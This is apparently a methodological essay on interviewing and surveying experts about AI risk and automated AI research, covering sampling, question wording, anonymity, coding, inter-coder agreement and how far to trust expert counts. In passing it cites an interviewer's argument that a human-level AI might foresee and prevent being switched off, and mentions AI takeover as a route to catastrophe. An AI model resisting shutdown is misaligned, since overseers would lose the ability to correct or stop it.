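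These figures are too high for samples recruited through friends, and a person who holds an objection may not mention it. Still, after about 25 interviews with one kind of expert, an analyst collecting reasons will usually learn more by interviewing another kind.

Speed matters too. McLean's interviews took almost a year, and most participants' views were between one and four months old when McLean wrote them up. Gates's interviews took about a month, but Russia invaded Ukraine partway through, and some participants brought up the invasion when they talked about risk. Interviewers should therefore record the date of each interview.

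### Wording the questions

McLean asked about "human-level AI", defined as AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a human. Participants often called this a bad definition and answered using one they preferred, or moved on to a question they found more interesting. They also interpreted "existential catastrophe" differently. Most took it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but some talked about a takeover by AI and others about permanent damage to society. McLean concedes that participants often answered subtly different questions, so two who each give a probability of 10% may be estimating the chances of different events.

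Such substitutions show which concepts experts find useful. The interviewer can let participants answer the question they prefer, write that question down, and then ask the original one again. McLean also changed the questions gradually in response to participants' comments, which probably improved the questions but made early and late interviews harder to compare. Interviewers can avoid most of this problem by trying the questions on two or three people first, then keeping the wording fixed for any question whose answers will be compared.

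Interviewers may choose a vague definition deliberately, but participants can then interpret it in different ways. Field and colleagues asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. They adapted this from a stricter definition, AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, because they wanted participants to describe the future they expected without being led. But a coding assistant from 2025 arguably already met the looser definition, so participants who called such AI a serious risk might have been thinking of anything from a slightly better assistant to a company with no human researchers.

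The order of questions can also lead people. The interviewer began by telling participants that the study was about how AI might accelerate AI research. The fourth question was whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year, and participants who did not know it heard a summary. The fifth was whether they could imagine a positive feedback loop, and it included an example. In the sixth, the interviewer described an intelligence explosion and asked whether they expected it. The interviewer did not ask what risks they saw until the tenth question, and in the eleventh asked how worried they were compared with other AI risks.

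By then each participant had spent perhaps half an hour on runaway progress, which may well have made it seem more likely and more alarming. Some wording pushed the other way, since the sixth question also asked whether participants were sceptical, and the twelfth asked whether measures against the risks could do more harm than good. Nobody knows how large the net effect was. Starting with an open question about AI risks would have shown how many participants raised automated research unprompted. Asking half the participants about risk before the scenario would have tested the effect directly, though with 12 or 13 people in each half, only a very large difference would have been visible.

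Gates started with open questions about what excited and worried people most in AI, and what the world would look like at least 50 years from now. The question about AGI then came with a long introduction. Gates described the progress since 2012, the surprising abilities of the language model GPT-3, and the money and talent pouring into the field, then asked whether AI able to replace all human jobs would ever arrive, and if so when. A participant who answered "never" had to disagree with the interviewer's account of the last ten years, or at least with where it seemed to be heading.

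Another of Gates's questions combined the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended with the claim that this is dangerous. Some participants objected that perfect alignment is not needed. They could accept the first claim and reject the second, but only two separate questions, not a single verdict on the argument, would have shown this. Field and colleagues' twelfth question asked four things: what measures are possible, which are most promising, what harms they might cause and how effective they are. Many people who hear four questions in a row answer only the last.

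Leibowich and colleagues used a script that avoids several of these faults. Each participant first chose a real project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken with the army of AI copies. The interviewer asked what would have stopped it from going faster, whether extra AI labour could get round each obstacle, and whether there were any other obstacles. After these questions, the interviewer read out a prepared list of possible gains, leaving out any the participant had already mentioned. Starting from a remembered project makes it harder to answer with a slogan, and holding back the list keeps participants' own ideas separate from the interviewer's.

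Some ambiguities remained even so. The researchers' estimates of how much time they would save if experiments never had bugs ranged from a 5% speed-up to a fivefold one. Some of them took "bug" to mean a coding error, but the word can also cover an experiment that turns out to address the wrong question. Part of what looks like a huge disagreement about research may therefore come from different interpretations of the word.

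Two other requests are useful in almost any interview about strategy. McLean asked participants to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, so that one influential person's opinion would not be repeated 17 times. Field and colleagues often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain an answer or a milestone to watch for. This is an easy way to find cruxes, though interviewers will need to ask follow-up questions to get precise answers.

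Fourteen questions in 40 to 60 minutes leave three or four minutes each, including follow-ups. If the questions don't fit, cutting some beforehand is better than skipping them during the interview. Gates tended to ask about interest in alignment research only if participants had accepted the earlier arguments, to avoid annoying the others. As a result, only 55 of the 97 participants answered, and they were not representative of the whole group.

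### Consent, anonymity and quotations

Researchers at AI companies may know things they are not allowed to share, and may hold opinions their employers would not like. Leibowich and colleagues therefore began each interview by promising anonymity, saying they would not ask for sensitive details of current work, explaining where they would publish, and offering to show the participant the report before publication. Avoiding sensitive details limits what a study can find out. It suits a question about how research works in general, but someone who wants to know how far one company has automated its research will need another source.

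Field and colleagues used a fuller script. The interviewer started recording, read out the terms and asked the participant to say "I confirm". Participants could skip any question, and they spoke for themselves, not their employers. They had 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers, after which the researchers would anonymise the transcript and delete the recording unless the participant wanted otherwise. Quotations would carry a number linked to an occupational group, and participants could review theirs before publication.

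Promising to let participants review their quotations makes anonymity harder, because researchers must still know who said what. They have to keep a list linking numbers to names, stored separately from the transcripts, and should tell participants when they will destroy it. Consent should also cover any outside company that handles the recording, since an employee of one AI company may reasonably object if it goes to another firm. Field and colleagues, for example, transcribed some interviews with a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper software and others with the commercial service Otter.AI.

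Removing names is not enough to keep participants anonymous in a small field. The main list of participants in the study by Field and colleagues gives only their role and type of employer, but an appendix names one PhD student's university next to a quotation. Anyone who knows which students there work on the subject could probably guess who it is. Before publication, someone who knows the field but did not take part in the study should try to identify each participant from all their quotations together, because details that seem harmless separately may identify someone when combined.

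McLean named many participants, so readers can check what else a person has written and consider what that person might gain from an answer. They can also notice, for example, that David Krueger, whom McLean quotes as finding it highly plausible that AI could go from manageable to out of control in under a month, later supervised and co-wrote the study by Field and colleagues. But naming participants can make them less candid, especially about McLean's fifth question, which asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. A person who thinks that the main funder or a former colleague made the worst mistake may prefer to mention one that is safer to criticise.

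Participants can make different choices about sharing their transcripts. Eleven of Gates's interviewees agreed in advance that Gates could share their anonymised transcripts, and two of them later allowed publication under their own names. The other 86 took part in a separate academic study reviewed by an ethics board, and Gates at first expected to keep their transcripts private. When Gates asked them months later, 72 of the 82 who replied agreed to share. In total, 83 people agreed to publication, enough for other researchers to check most of the analysis against what people said. Asking everyone at the start, with a separate answer for each kind of use, would have made the second request unnecessary.

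Researchers also need a rule for editing quotations. Owen removed fillers, repetitions and modifiers such as "very", and marked larger cuts with square brackets. Most of these edits are harmless, but words that express degree should stay, because "very unlikely" and "unlikely" are different forecasts. Participants who review their quotations should be free to correct errors and remove identifying details. If someone withdraws an opinion, the researcher should respect that, but can still report how many participants softened or withdrew a statement.

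Anonymity would matter even more if a government conducted the interviews. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an article about the 25 interviews, Field (2026) proposes a permanent programme of anonymous interviews in which a US government centre would regularly ask company researchers what they see and expect, separately from what their employers say in public. Such a programme could pick up a change within months. But researchers might fear that their answers would reach a regulator with their employer's name attached, so their anonymity would need legal protection, not just an interviewer's promise.

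### When the interview changes the answer

Gates argued with participants, which was partly the purpose of the interviews. When someone said that people would simply switch off a dangerous AI, Gates often replied that a system as intelligent as a human might foresee this and prevent it. Gates recommended the transcripts to people who wanted to persuade AI researchers to take the risks seriously, and compared the conversations to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are to changing their beliefs. Gates thought it helped to be friendly, to know the technical arguments and to have some standing in the participant's world. Interviewers need the same qualities to get frank answers, so those who are good at getting them are probably also good at persuading people.

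Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the academic study to ask about the effects, and 82 answered. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask the other 11 interviewees these questions, so the 42 make up 43% of all 97.

The answers do not show that half of the participants adopted Gates's view. A participant could report "a lasting effect" after becoming more confident that the worries are misplaced, and people who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions reported an effect more often than those who had accepted it. The study had no comparison group, and several striking AI papers appeared in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up. Some people may also have said yes out of politeness. None of the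 13 participants who had expressed interest in alignment research later reported doing anything new. Still, the figure is high enough that interviewers should not assume an hour of friendly argument has no lasting effect on participants.

Whether this spoils a study depends on its purpose. An analyst who wants to know what researchers already believe can rely only on answers given before the arguing starts. In Gates's interviews, 30 people said at some point that AGI would never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date for it. In the four cases that were checked, the date came later in the conversation. Of the 97 people interviewed, 73 (75%) said at some point that AGI would come. If all nine had said "never" first, the share at the start, which is the figure this analyst needs, would have been 66%.

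Persuasion also makes it harder to measure how the same people's views change over time. If Gates had interviewed the 97 again in 2023 and found them more worried, part of the change might have come from the first interview, and researchers who had never met Gates might not have changed their views. A standing government programme would have the same problem, so it would need to bring in new participants each round and compare their answers with those of returning participants.

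Arguing with participants is often the best way to collect their reasons, as opposed to their opinions. A participant who has to answer an objection will usually produce a better argument than their first, or discover that there isn't a better one. To study how experts respond to a particular claim, the interviewer can present it to them and record how their views change. One interview can collect both opinions and reasons if the interviewer asks for opinions first, challenges them second, and keeps the two sets of answers separate.

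Participants may also guess what the interviewer wants to hear. The consent script of Field and colleagues named Krueger as supervisor before the first question, and anyone who knew Krueger's published views could have guessed which answers would be welcome. Interviews can also change the interviewer's views. Field writes that the case for concern was harder to dismiss after 25 interviews than at the start. That may be a reasonable response to good arguments, but an interviewer whose views are shifting may follow up differently in the twentieth interview than in the second. Interviewers could at least track this drift by writing down their own forecast before the first interview and after every fifth.

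### A protocol for the reporting rule

Suppose an analyst wants to advise Congress on the quarterly reporting rule for AI companies. Twenty-four 50-minute interviews would be a reasonable start, with six people from each of four groups: current AI company staff who measure or manage research, former staff, officials who would read the reports, and people who have administered or complied with disclosure rules in another industry, such as finance. At least one person in each group should have publicly opposed such rules. In the invitation, the analyst names the study's funder and describes the subject as how companies and governments keep track of AI research.

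Before the interview, each participant fills in a short form. It asks for the probability that AI will do most of the research at a leading company by the end of 2028, and for a rating of the proposed rule from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Participants also choose whether the analyst may quote them by name, quote them by occupation, or only use what they say as background. The interviewer then asks every participant these questions in the same order:

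1. How can anyone tell how much of a company's research AI is doing?
2. If that share doubled in six months, who outside the company would notice, and how?
3. What would companies publish about this if no law required it?
4. Here is a one-paragraph draft of the rule. What would a company have to do to produce the figure?
5. How could a company obey the rule and still give officials the wrong picture?
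6. If a report showed 80% instead of 30%, what could an official do about it, and how quickly?
7. What would you have to learn to change your mind about the rule?
8. What should I have asked you?

The interviewer asks the first three questions before showing the draft, so that participants can say whether there is a problem before they see a solution. These questions don't mention an intelligence explosion, so any participant who brings one up does so unprompted. A former company employee may have little to say about the sixth question, and an official may have little to say about the fourth. The interviewer still asks them and records "don't know" as an answer, because it would be a serious finding if no official knew how to use the rule.

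In the last ten minutes, the interviewer presents the strongest available argument against the participant's position. The interviewer might tell a supporter that companies will choose whichever measure makes them look good, or tell an opponent that a company's internal progress could get far ahead of its products on sale before anyone outside knew. The participant then answers the two questions on the form again. The analyst reports the first set of answers as the experts' opinions, and the difference between the two sets as their response to the argument.

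Finally, the interviewer asks who would disagree most strongly with what the participant has just said, and invites that person next.

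## Analysing interviews and deciding how far to trust them

Twenty-four interviews of 50 minutes each produce 20 hours of recordings and perhaps 180,000 words of transcript. An analyst who works from memory will tend to recall vivid remarks and those they already agreed with. Coding the transcripts reduces this problem. The analyst labels passages by theme, then compares participants and counts how many raised each point.

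### From transcript to theme

A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract risk behind it. Field labelled this the specification problem. Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or too late to help. Field grouped the labels for all these concerns under a broader theme, the difficulty of putting red lines into practice.

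Field wrote the codes after reading the transcripts, which researchers call inductive coding. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of specialists in AI safety and ethics, started with codes based on its research questions and refined them as new themes emerged. An analyst of the reporting rule would want fixed codes for whether officials could use a report, because codes written in advance keep the analysis tied to the decision. The analyst would also want to add codes after reading the transcripts, to capture points that nobody expected, including whatever participants say the interviewer should have asked.

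*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of people who defend organisations against cyberattacks, describes the steps clearly. The whole team read four transcripts and drafted a list of codes (a codebook). Two researchers then coded every interview separately, in rounds of three or four, merging their codes and settling disagreements after each round. The team stopped recruiting when interviews 19 to 25 produced no substantial new themes. This rule is reasonable for finding common themes but poor for finding rare ones, since a view held by one person in ten has a 48% chance of not coming up in seven interviews.

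Codes that lead to different advice should stay separate, because merging them can hide differences that matter. The two researchers first had separate codes for using AI to write scripts and using it to write rules for detecting attacks, then combined them as "security engineering", which probably did no harm in their study. In a study of the reporting rule, it would be a mistake to combine "companies will manipulate the figure" with "companies will measure it carelessly", because penalties might solve the first problem and a standard definition the second.

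The researcher also needs a rule for participants who contradict themselves. Ninety-five people responded to Gates's argument about AI systems failing to do what their designers intended. During the conversation, 55 of them accepted it at least once and 58 rejected it at least once, so at least 18 did both. The analysis counted anyone who ever accepted the argument as accepting it, which gives 58%. If it had counted anyone who ever rejected the argument as rejecting it, at most 37 people, or 39%, would have counted as accepting it. Neither rule is wrong, but either percentage alone is misleading. It would be better to report the people who changed their answer as a separate group.

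### Agreement between coders

Two people can read the same transcript and code it differently, so in careful studies at least two people code the same material separately and measure how often they agree. For example, two coders might each read 25 transcripts, decide whether each participant supports a reporting rule, and then count how often their decisions match.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
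|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 25 |

They agree on 21 of the 25, or 84%. But each coder says yes 60% of the time, so even if they were guessing at those rates they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

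κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), four researchers independently coded some of their interviews and required a score above 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for more than two coders. The example above scores 0.673 on alpha, so it would just pass, but one more disagreement would lower the score to about 0.6. The number of supporters could still be from 13 to 17, depending on how the coders settle the four transcripts they disagree about.

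Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone interviewed holds the same view. If each coder had marked 23 of the 25 transcripts as yes, and they had again agreed on 21, all of them yes, chance agreement would be 85%. Kappa would be about −0.09, which is worse than chance, even though the coders agreed 84% of the time. Researchers who report near-unanimity should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa.

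Coders also find it easier to agree on what people think than on why. *Cognitive Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) asked 17 computing students and four instructors whether the importance of various skills would change, and why. In the first round, the coders agreed every time on whether a person's answer had changed, but only 52% of the time on the reason. Overall agreement rose from 57.1% to 85.7% after they met and coded again. Some of that increase may reflect an understanding between the coders that an outsider with the same codebook would lack. The agreement score for reasons matters most, since reasons are the main thing interviews offer over surveys.

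Field coded the 25 interviews alone, and the paper gives no agreement score. For the charts, which sort participants by their position on questions such as red lines, the researchers used the AI model Claude. It received one transcript at a time, with instructions to quote the relevant passages, choose a category and note whether the participant had stated the position explicitly. The quotations are useful because a person can check them quickly. But the example prompt in the appendix also included the type of organisation the participant worked for. One of the study's main findings is that company researchers and academics think differently, and this detail could bias Claude towards classifying academics' ambiguous answers as sceptical. Running the same prompts without it would show whether this happened, though some answers would still reveal where participants work.

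*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) used three AI models to code the same survey responses, with each model giving a reason before choosing a code. It calculated agreement for every theme and kept a code if two of the three models chose it. Comparing the models shows where the coding is unstable, which a single model cannot do. However, the three models probably learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistake, so their codes should still be compared with a human coder's. For Field and colleagues' four charts, a second person would have needed to make only 100 judgements.

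### What the interviewers found

Twenty of Field and colleagues' 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse by speeding up progress in general, and 17 feared that people and institutions would fall behind. Most of the concern was about broad effects like these rather than one specific disaster. Sixteen participants expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 were both sceptical and seriously concerned, and apparently thought the danger did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

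Seventeen participants expected AI to go through roughly the same stages. It would first speed up programmers, then handle parts of the research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI, as did participants in Owen's 2024 interviews for Epoch AI. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty would be telling the good ones from the bad. Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. Sceptics often preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

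McLean found more disagreement among AI safety experts than expected. Participants most often described catastrophe as a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with people's, but some were more worried about extreme inequality, a collapse of trust in institutions or a gradual loss of human control. When McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, nine of the 17 mentioned relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight said the community was too insular. Because McLean offered no list of mistakes to choose from, these counts are stronger evidence than if the same number had agreed with a criticism the interviewer suggested.

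Of the 73 researchers who told Gates that AGI would come, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). These forecasts date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would expect now. Their objections to arguments for AI risk remain more useful, because an analyst can still examine each one on its merits. Many thought that developers would solve the problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing, or that people would not give a powerful system badly designed goals. Seventeen considered misuse of AI a bigger problem.

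### What a count can show

McLean warns that "N respondents held view X" does not mean that everyone else disagreed, because not every topic came up in every interview. The number tells readers only that at least that many people held the view and thought it important enough to mention. The range of possible support is often enormous:

| View among McLean's 17 participants | For | Against | Unknown | Possible share in favour |
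|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 | 6 | 41–76% |
| A takeover by misaligned AI is a plausible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 | 8 | 41–88% |
| A very fast takeoff is likely | 4 | 1 | 12 | 24–94% |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 | 13 | 18–94% |

The low end of each range assumes that everyone whose view is unknown disagrees, and the high end assumes that they all agree. An interviewer can narrow these ranges by listing the points raised in the first few interviews and asking every later participant about them near the end of the interview, recording these prompted answers separately.

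Even when everyone answers, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If Field and colleagues' participants were a random sample from a large population of experts, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) would give a range for the share of that population who consider automated AI research one of the gravest risks. With *p* as the share in the sample, *n* as the number of participants and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the range are

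[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 20 out of 25, this gives about 61% to 91%. So random sampling error alone would not turn the majority into a minority.

But the sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. If none of them shared the concern, the proportion among all 182 would be 20/182, or 11%. If they all did, it would be 177/182, or 97%. To narrow this range, an analyst has to make an assumption about the missing people and defend it. A majority of the 182 would share the concern if at least 72 of the 157 did, which is 46%. That seems plausible, because the researchers invited people who worked on related subjects, but people who find the topic silly are less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

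A one-question email to the 157 would have narrowed the possible range. If 50 had replied and half of them had shared the concern, the range would have been 25% to 84%. That is still wide, but the replies would also have shown whether people who declined an interview differ much from those who accepted.

Readers should also compare a study's abstract with its results. According to the abstract of Field and colleagues' paper, 17 of 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. In the body, only 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six gave a more complicated answer.

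The paper does not explain the gap, which may arise partly because the abstract's wording is looser. Someone who expects companies to sell a weaker version and keep the best one for themselves could count as expecting systems to be "increasingly reserved" for internal use. Field's later article says that "most" of the 20 expect AI to be increasingly hidden from the public. Only half are in the internal group, which suggests that Field counted at least some of the six mixed answers. But adding all six to the ten gives 16, not 17. The seventeenth might be a participant whose answer was unclear, or one count might come from Field's coding and the other from Claude's. The mixed answers matter a great deal to an official considering a reporting rule, because a company that sells only weakened versions can mislead outsiders about its progress without hiding its products. It is therefore best to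 cite all the groups: ten, four, six and five unclear.

There are similar discrepancies elsewhere. The abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it appeared in only six transcripts. In one part of the paper, all but one participant accept that AI could improve itself autonomously, but in another, two clearly dismiss recursive self-improvement. The results contain five clear statements of preference for transparency, while the abstract reports support from "almost all" participants and Field's article reports universal agreement on visibility. These may partly be answers to different questions, since a person can favour transparency without preferring it to red lines. But the paper gives a count only for the five, so an analyst advising Congress should not rely on the claim that nearly all experts support transparency.

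### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI can do the work of human AI researchers. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more divided and more often saw major obstacles. The two groups had only seven and nine people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. All the company researchers reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. A PhD student, by contrast, doubted that most AI researchers think about self-improving AI at all.

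One explanation is that company researchers know more. They use new systems before anyone else and have seen progress exceed expectations. One participant recalled hearing several arguments that progress would stop, all of which turned out to be false. If this explanation is right, outsiders should move towards the company researchers' view.

Another explanation is that companies attract and reward people who expect AI to transform the world. Such people are more likely to leave a university for a company that is building AI, and companies that need money from investors have reason to exaggerate. Working at such a company may then strengthen the beliefs people joined with. If this accounts for the whole difference, outsiders can learn nothing about the technology from company researchers' confidence.

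Academics also have incentives. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Another participant said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought these academics might lose funding. An analyst who discounts the company view because of investors should discount academic scepticism too.

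Both explanations are probably partly true, and how much each matters depends on the claim. A company researcher has an advantage in judging how well an unreleased system writes code, or how much time it saves. The advantage is smaller in judging whether each improvement will make the next one come faster, because nobody has seen that happen yet. The four former employees in this study had mixed views, so they don't help much in separating the effect of knowledge from that of incentives. They may also not be free to speak openly, since some of McLean's participants complained that contracts restrict what people can say about a former employer, in some cases for life.

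More data may not end the disagreement about automated AI research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, and so can interpret the same new figures differently. Interviewers should ask about these assumptions, for example whether a thousand extra AI researchers would speed up a company that had no extra computing power for their experiments.

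### How far to change one's mind

Suppose an analyst is initially 30% confident that automated AI research is one of the gravest AI risks, and that an expert would agree 80% of the time if this were true and 40% of the time even if it were false, because people who worry about the subject are more likely to study it. One expert's yes then doubles the odds (0.8/0.4 = 2), and one expert's no divides them by three (0.2/0.6 = 1/3). If 25 experts formed their opinions independently and 20 said yes, the odds would be multiplied by 2²⁰/3⁵, or about 4,300, and the analyst would be more than 99.9% confident.

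An analyst should not become that confident after 25 interviews. The experts read the same papers, talk to each other and hear the same arguments, so the twentieth yes adds much less evidence than the first. To correct roughly for this, the analyst can replace *n* experts with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two experts' answers. If ρ is 0.2, 25 experts provide about as much information as 4.3 independent ones, and even 1,000 would provide only about as much as five. If the 25 interviews are counted as four, with three yeses and one no, the odds are multiplied by 2³/3, or about 2.7, and the analyst's confidence rises from 30% to 53%. Nobody knows ρ for this group, but the experts' answers are clearly not independent.

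Some interviewees seem to have drawn their opinions from the same sources. Field and colleagues' participants said that people with similar employers tended to think alike. Several of them cited the same data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that AI can complete alone, so a flaw in that data would weaken several opinions. Four of McLean's participants thought that people in AI safety defer too much to a few leading thinkers, and one suspected that many do so without realising it.

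How far an analyst needs to trust an expert also depends on whether the expert offers testimony or an argument. If a company researcher reports that colleagues regularly discuss self-improving AI, the analyst has to judge whether the researcher was in a position to know and had a reason to mislead. An argument needs much less trust because the analyst can examine it directly, and an analyst who finds it convincing doesn't need to know how many experts agree. McLean had worried that research to improve society's understanding of AI would also speed up AI development. Only four of McLean's participants argued that improving this understanding is reliably helpful, but the interviews changed McLean's mind. Ajeya Cotra compared the situation to cars driving through fog towards a cliff, with gold along the way. Clearing the fog may make them drive faster, but they are heading for the cliff anyway.

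Forecasts require the most trust because an outsider cannot check the event or all of the expert's reasons. They deserve somewhat more weight when they go against the expert's apparent incentives. One professor, who described scepticism among academics, told Field and colleagues that there was no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A company researcher expected gradual change and denied that self-improvement would start suddenly. Such remarks are more informative than another confident forecast from a company or another sceptical one from a university.

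After the interviews, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research", according to Field. This makes it much less likely that Field and colleagues happened to interview a few unusually worried employees. But the statement isn't evidence of what academics think, and the signatories share many sources and incentives with the people interviewed.

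### Open Philanthropy's conversations

The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used conversations with experts to help decide how much priority to give AI risk. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had been sceptical of MIRI's arguments about AI risk for years, partly because so few qualified people endorsed them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls assuming that computer scientists had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them.

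From 2013, talks with friends who worked on AI led Karnofsky to doubt this. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of appearing unserious, but didn't seem to have specific reasons to dismiss it. In 2014, staff interviewed senior researchers including Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was then an unplanned test. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or reject the book, but it received a lot of positive attention, and he found the published criticisms weak. By early 2015 he had concluded that no established field was expert in the risks of advanced AI.

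The lesson is useful but easy to abuse, since supporters of any unpopular idea can claim that experts haven't engaged with it. Interviewing the experts partly tests that claim. They may turn out to have detailed objections that they hadn't voiced, but if they are hearing the argument for the first time, their earlier silence was weak evidence against it. Gates's interviews later gave some support to Karnofsky's interpretation, because most of the researchers interviewed had never heard of AI alignment.

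Open Philanthropy published some of this evidence. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists whom staff consulted and which conversations have published notes, and acknowledges many informal discussions with two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. A note from May 2015, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*, summarises one conversation in three points. Christiano was highly uncertain whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk overall, but thought that a safety-minded funder entering the field would probably reduce the risks from AI. Readers can see both his opinion and a possible incentive for it, because researchers in a small field may benefit from a new funder.

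Open Philanthropy's staff were less careful in interpreting an open letter about AI research that many experts signed in early 2015. If the signatories meant to support work on the risk of losing control of AI, staff would take the risk more seriously. If they had signed without really considering it, staff would also lean towards concern, because the people best placed to examine the risk might not be doing so. Either case could be a good reason for a funder to act, since neglected problems often leave more useful work to pay for. But they can't both be evidence that the risk is high, because if learning that one is true would raise the probability, learning that the other is true must lower it.

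Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on detailed discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, all close friends and early in their careers. These three and three other researchers listed the main unsolved problems in AI and possible ways to solve them. No problem on the list clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined estimates implied a probability of at least 10%.

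This process was better than a quick survey in some ways. The advisers had divided the question into technical problems and spent months on it, and Karnofsky could ask them to explain their reasoning. He also named findings that would have led him to a much lower estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or more pessimistic advisers. But six researchers, half of them his friends, are a small group and share many sources. Karnofsky discussed his conclusions with other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found them clearly unreasonable. This is a weak test because many different estimates would pass it.

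Outsiders could not check the most important step because the list of problems and the individual estimates were unpublished. Karnofsky admitted this, and said that readers would have to become experts or build their own trusted relationships with experts to reach the same view. This limits how far the judgement should persuade anyone else. Publishing a draft of the list with anonymous estimates, and adding a researcher who expected slow progress, would have given readers more evidence to judge it by.

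Karnofsky thought that without this judgement, AI risk would probably have remained one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but at a lower priority. The estimate of "at least 10%" will be hard to score when the 20 years end in 2036, because it is compatible with either outcome. Karnofsky wrote that, ideally, leading researchers from several fields would have discussed the question at length and perhaps given forecasts through a Delphi process, but that persuading them to take part might have taken years, if it was possible at all.

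## Surveys, Delphi panels and structured disagreement

After 24 interviews about the reporting rule, an analyst knows why people support or oppose it, but not how common each view is or the probability of the events their arguments depend on. Surveys and expert panels can estimate both. They become useful when new interviews bring few new reasons and participants understand the main terms in the same way. If participants understand the terms differently, a survey will only average answers to different questions. Before starting, it also helps to check that some plausible result would change the advice.

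The results depend on how the analyst words the questions, chooses the participants and combines their answers, and on what the participants learn about one another's answers.

### How wording changes the answer

For years, the most quoted figures on timelines came from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2023 and published in 2025. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2061 in a study from 2018, as Sarma and colleagues note. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap between them is still instructive, because full automation should be possible no later than machines outperform humans at every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people could also do every job. Quoting only one of the two dates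 therefore doesn't accurately report what AI researchers expect.

The format of the answer can matter even more. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an earlier survey by the same institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered with "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The second version changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. An analyst who asks about very unlikely events should try both formats on a few people before choosing one.

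A subtler problem arose in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The first LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" in 2030.

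How likely rapid progress is and what share of the panel will choose "rapid" are questions that can have different answers even for a perfectly logical person. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a probability of 23%, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. They should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, so nobody knows whether the 23% is a probability of rapid progress or a forecast of the panel's share.

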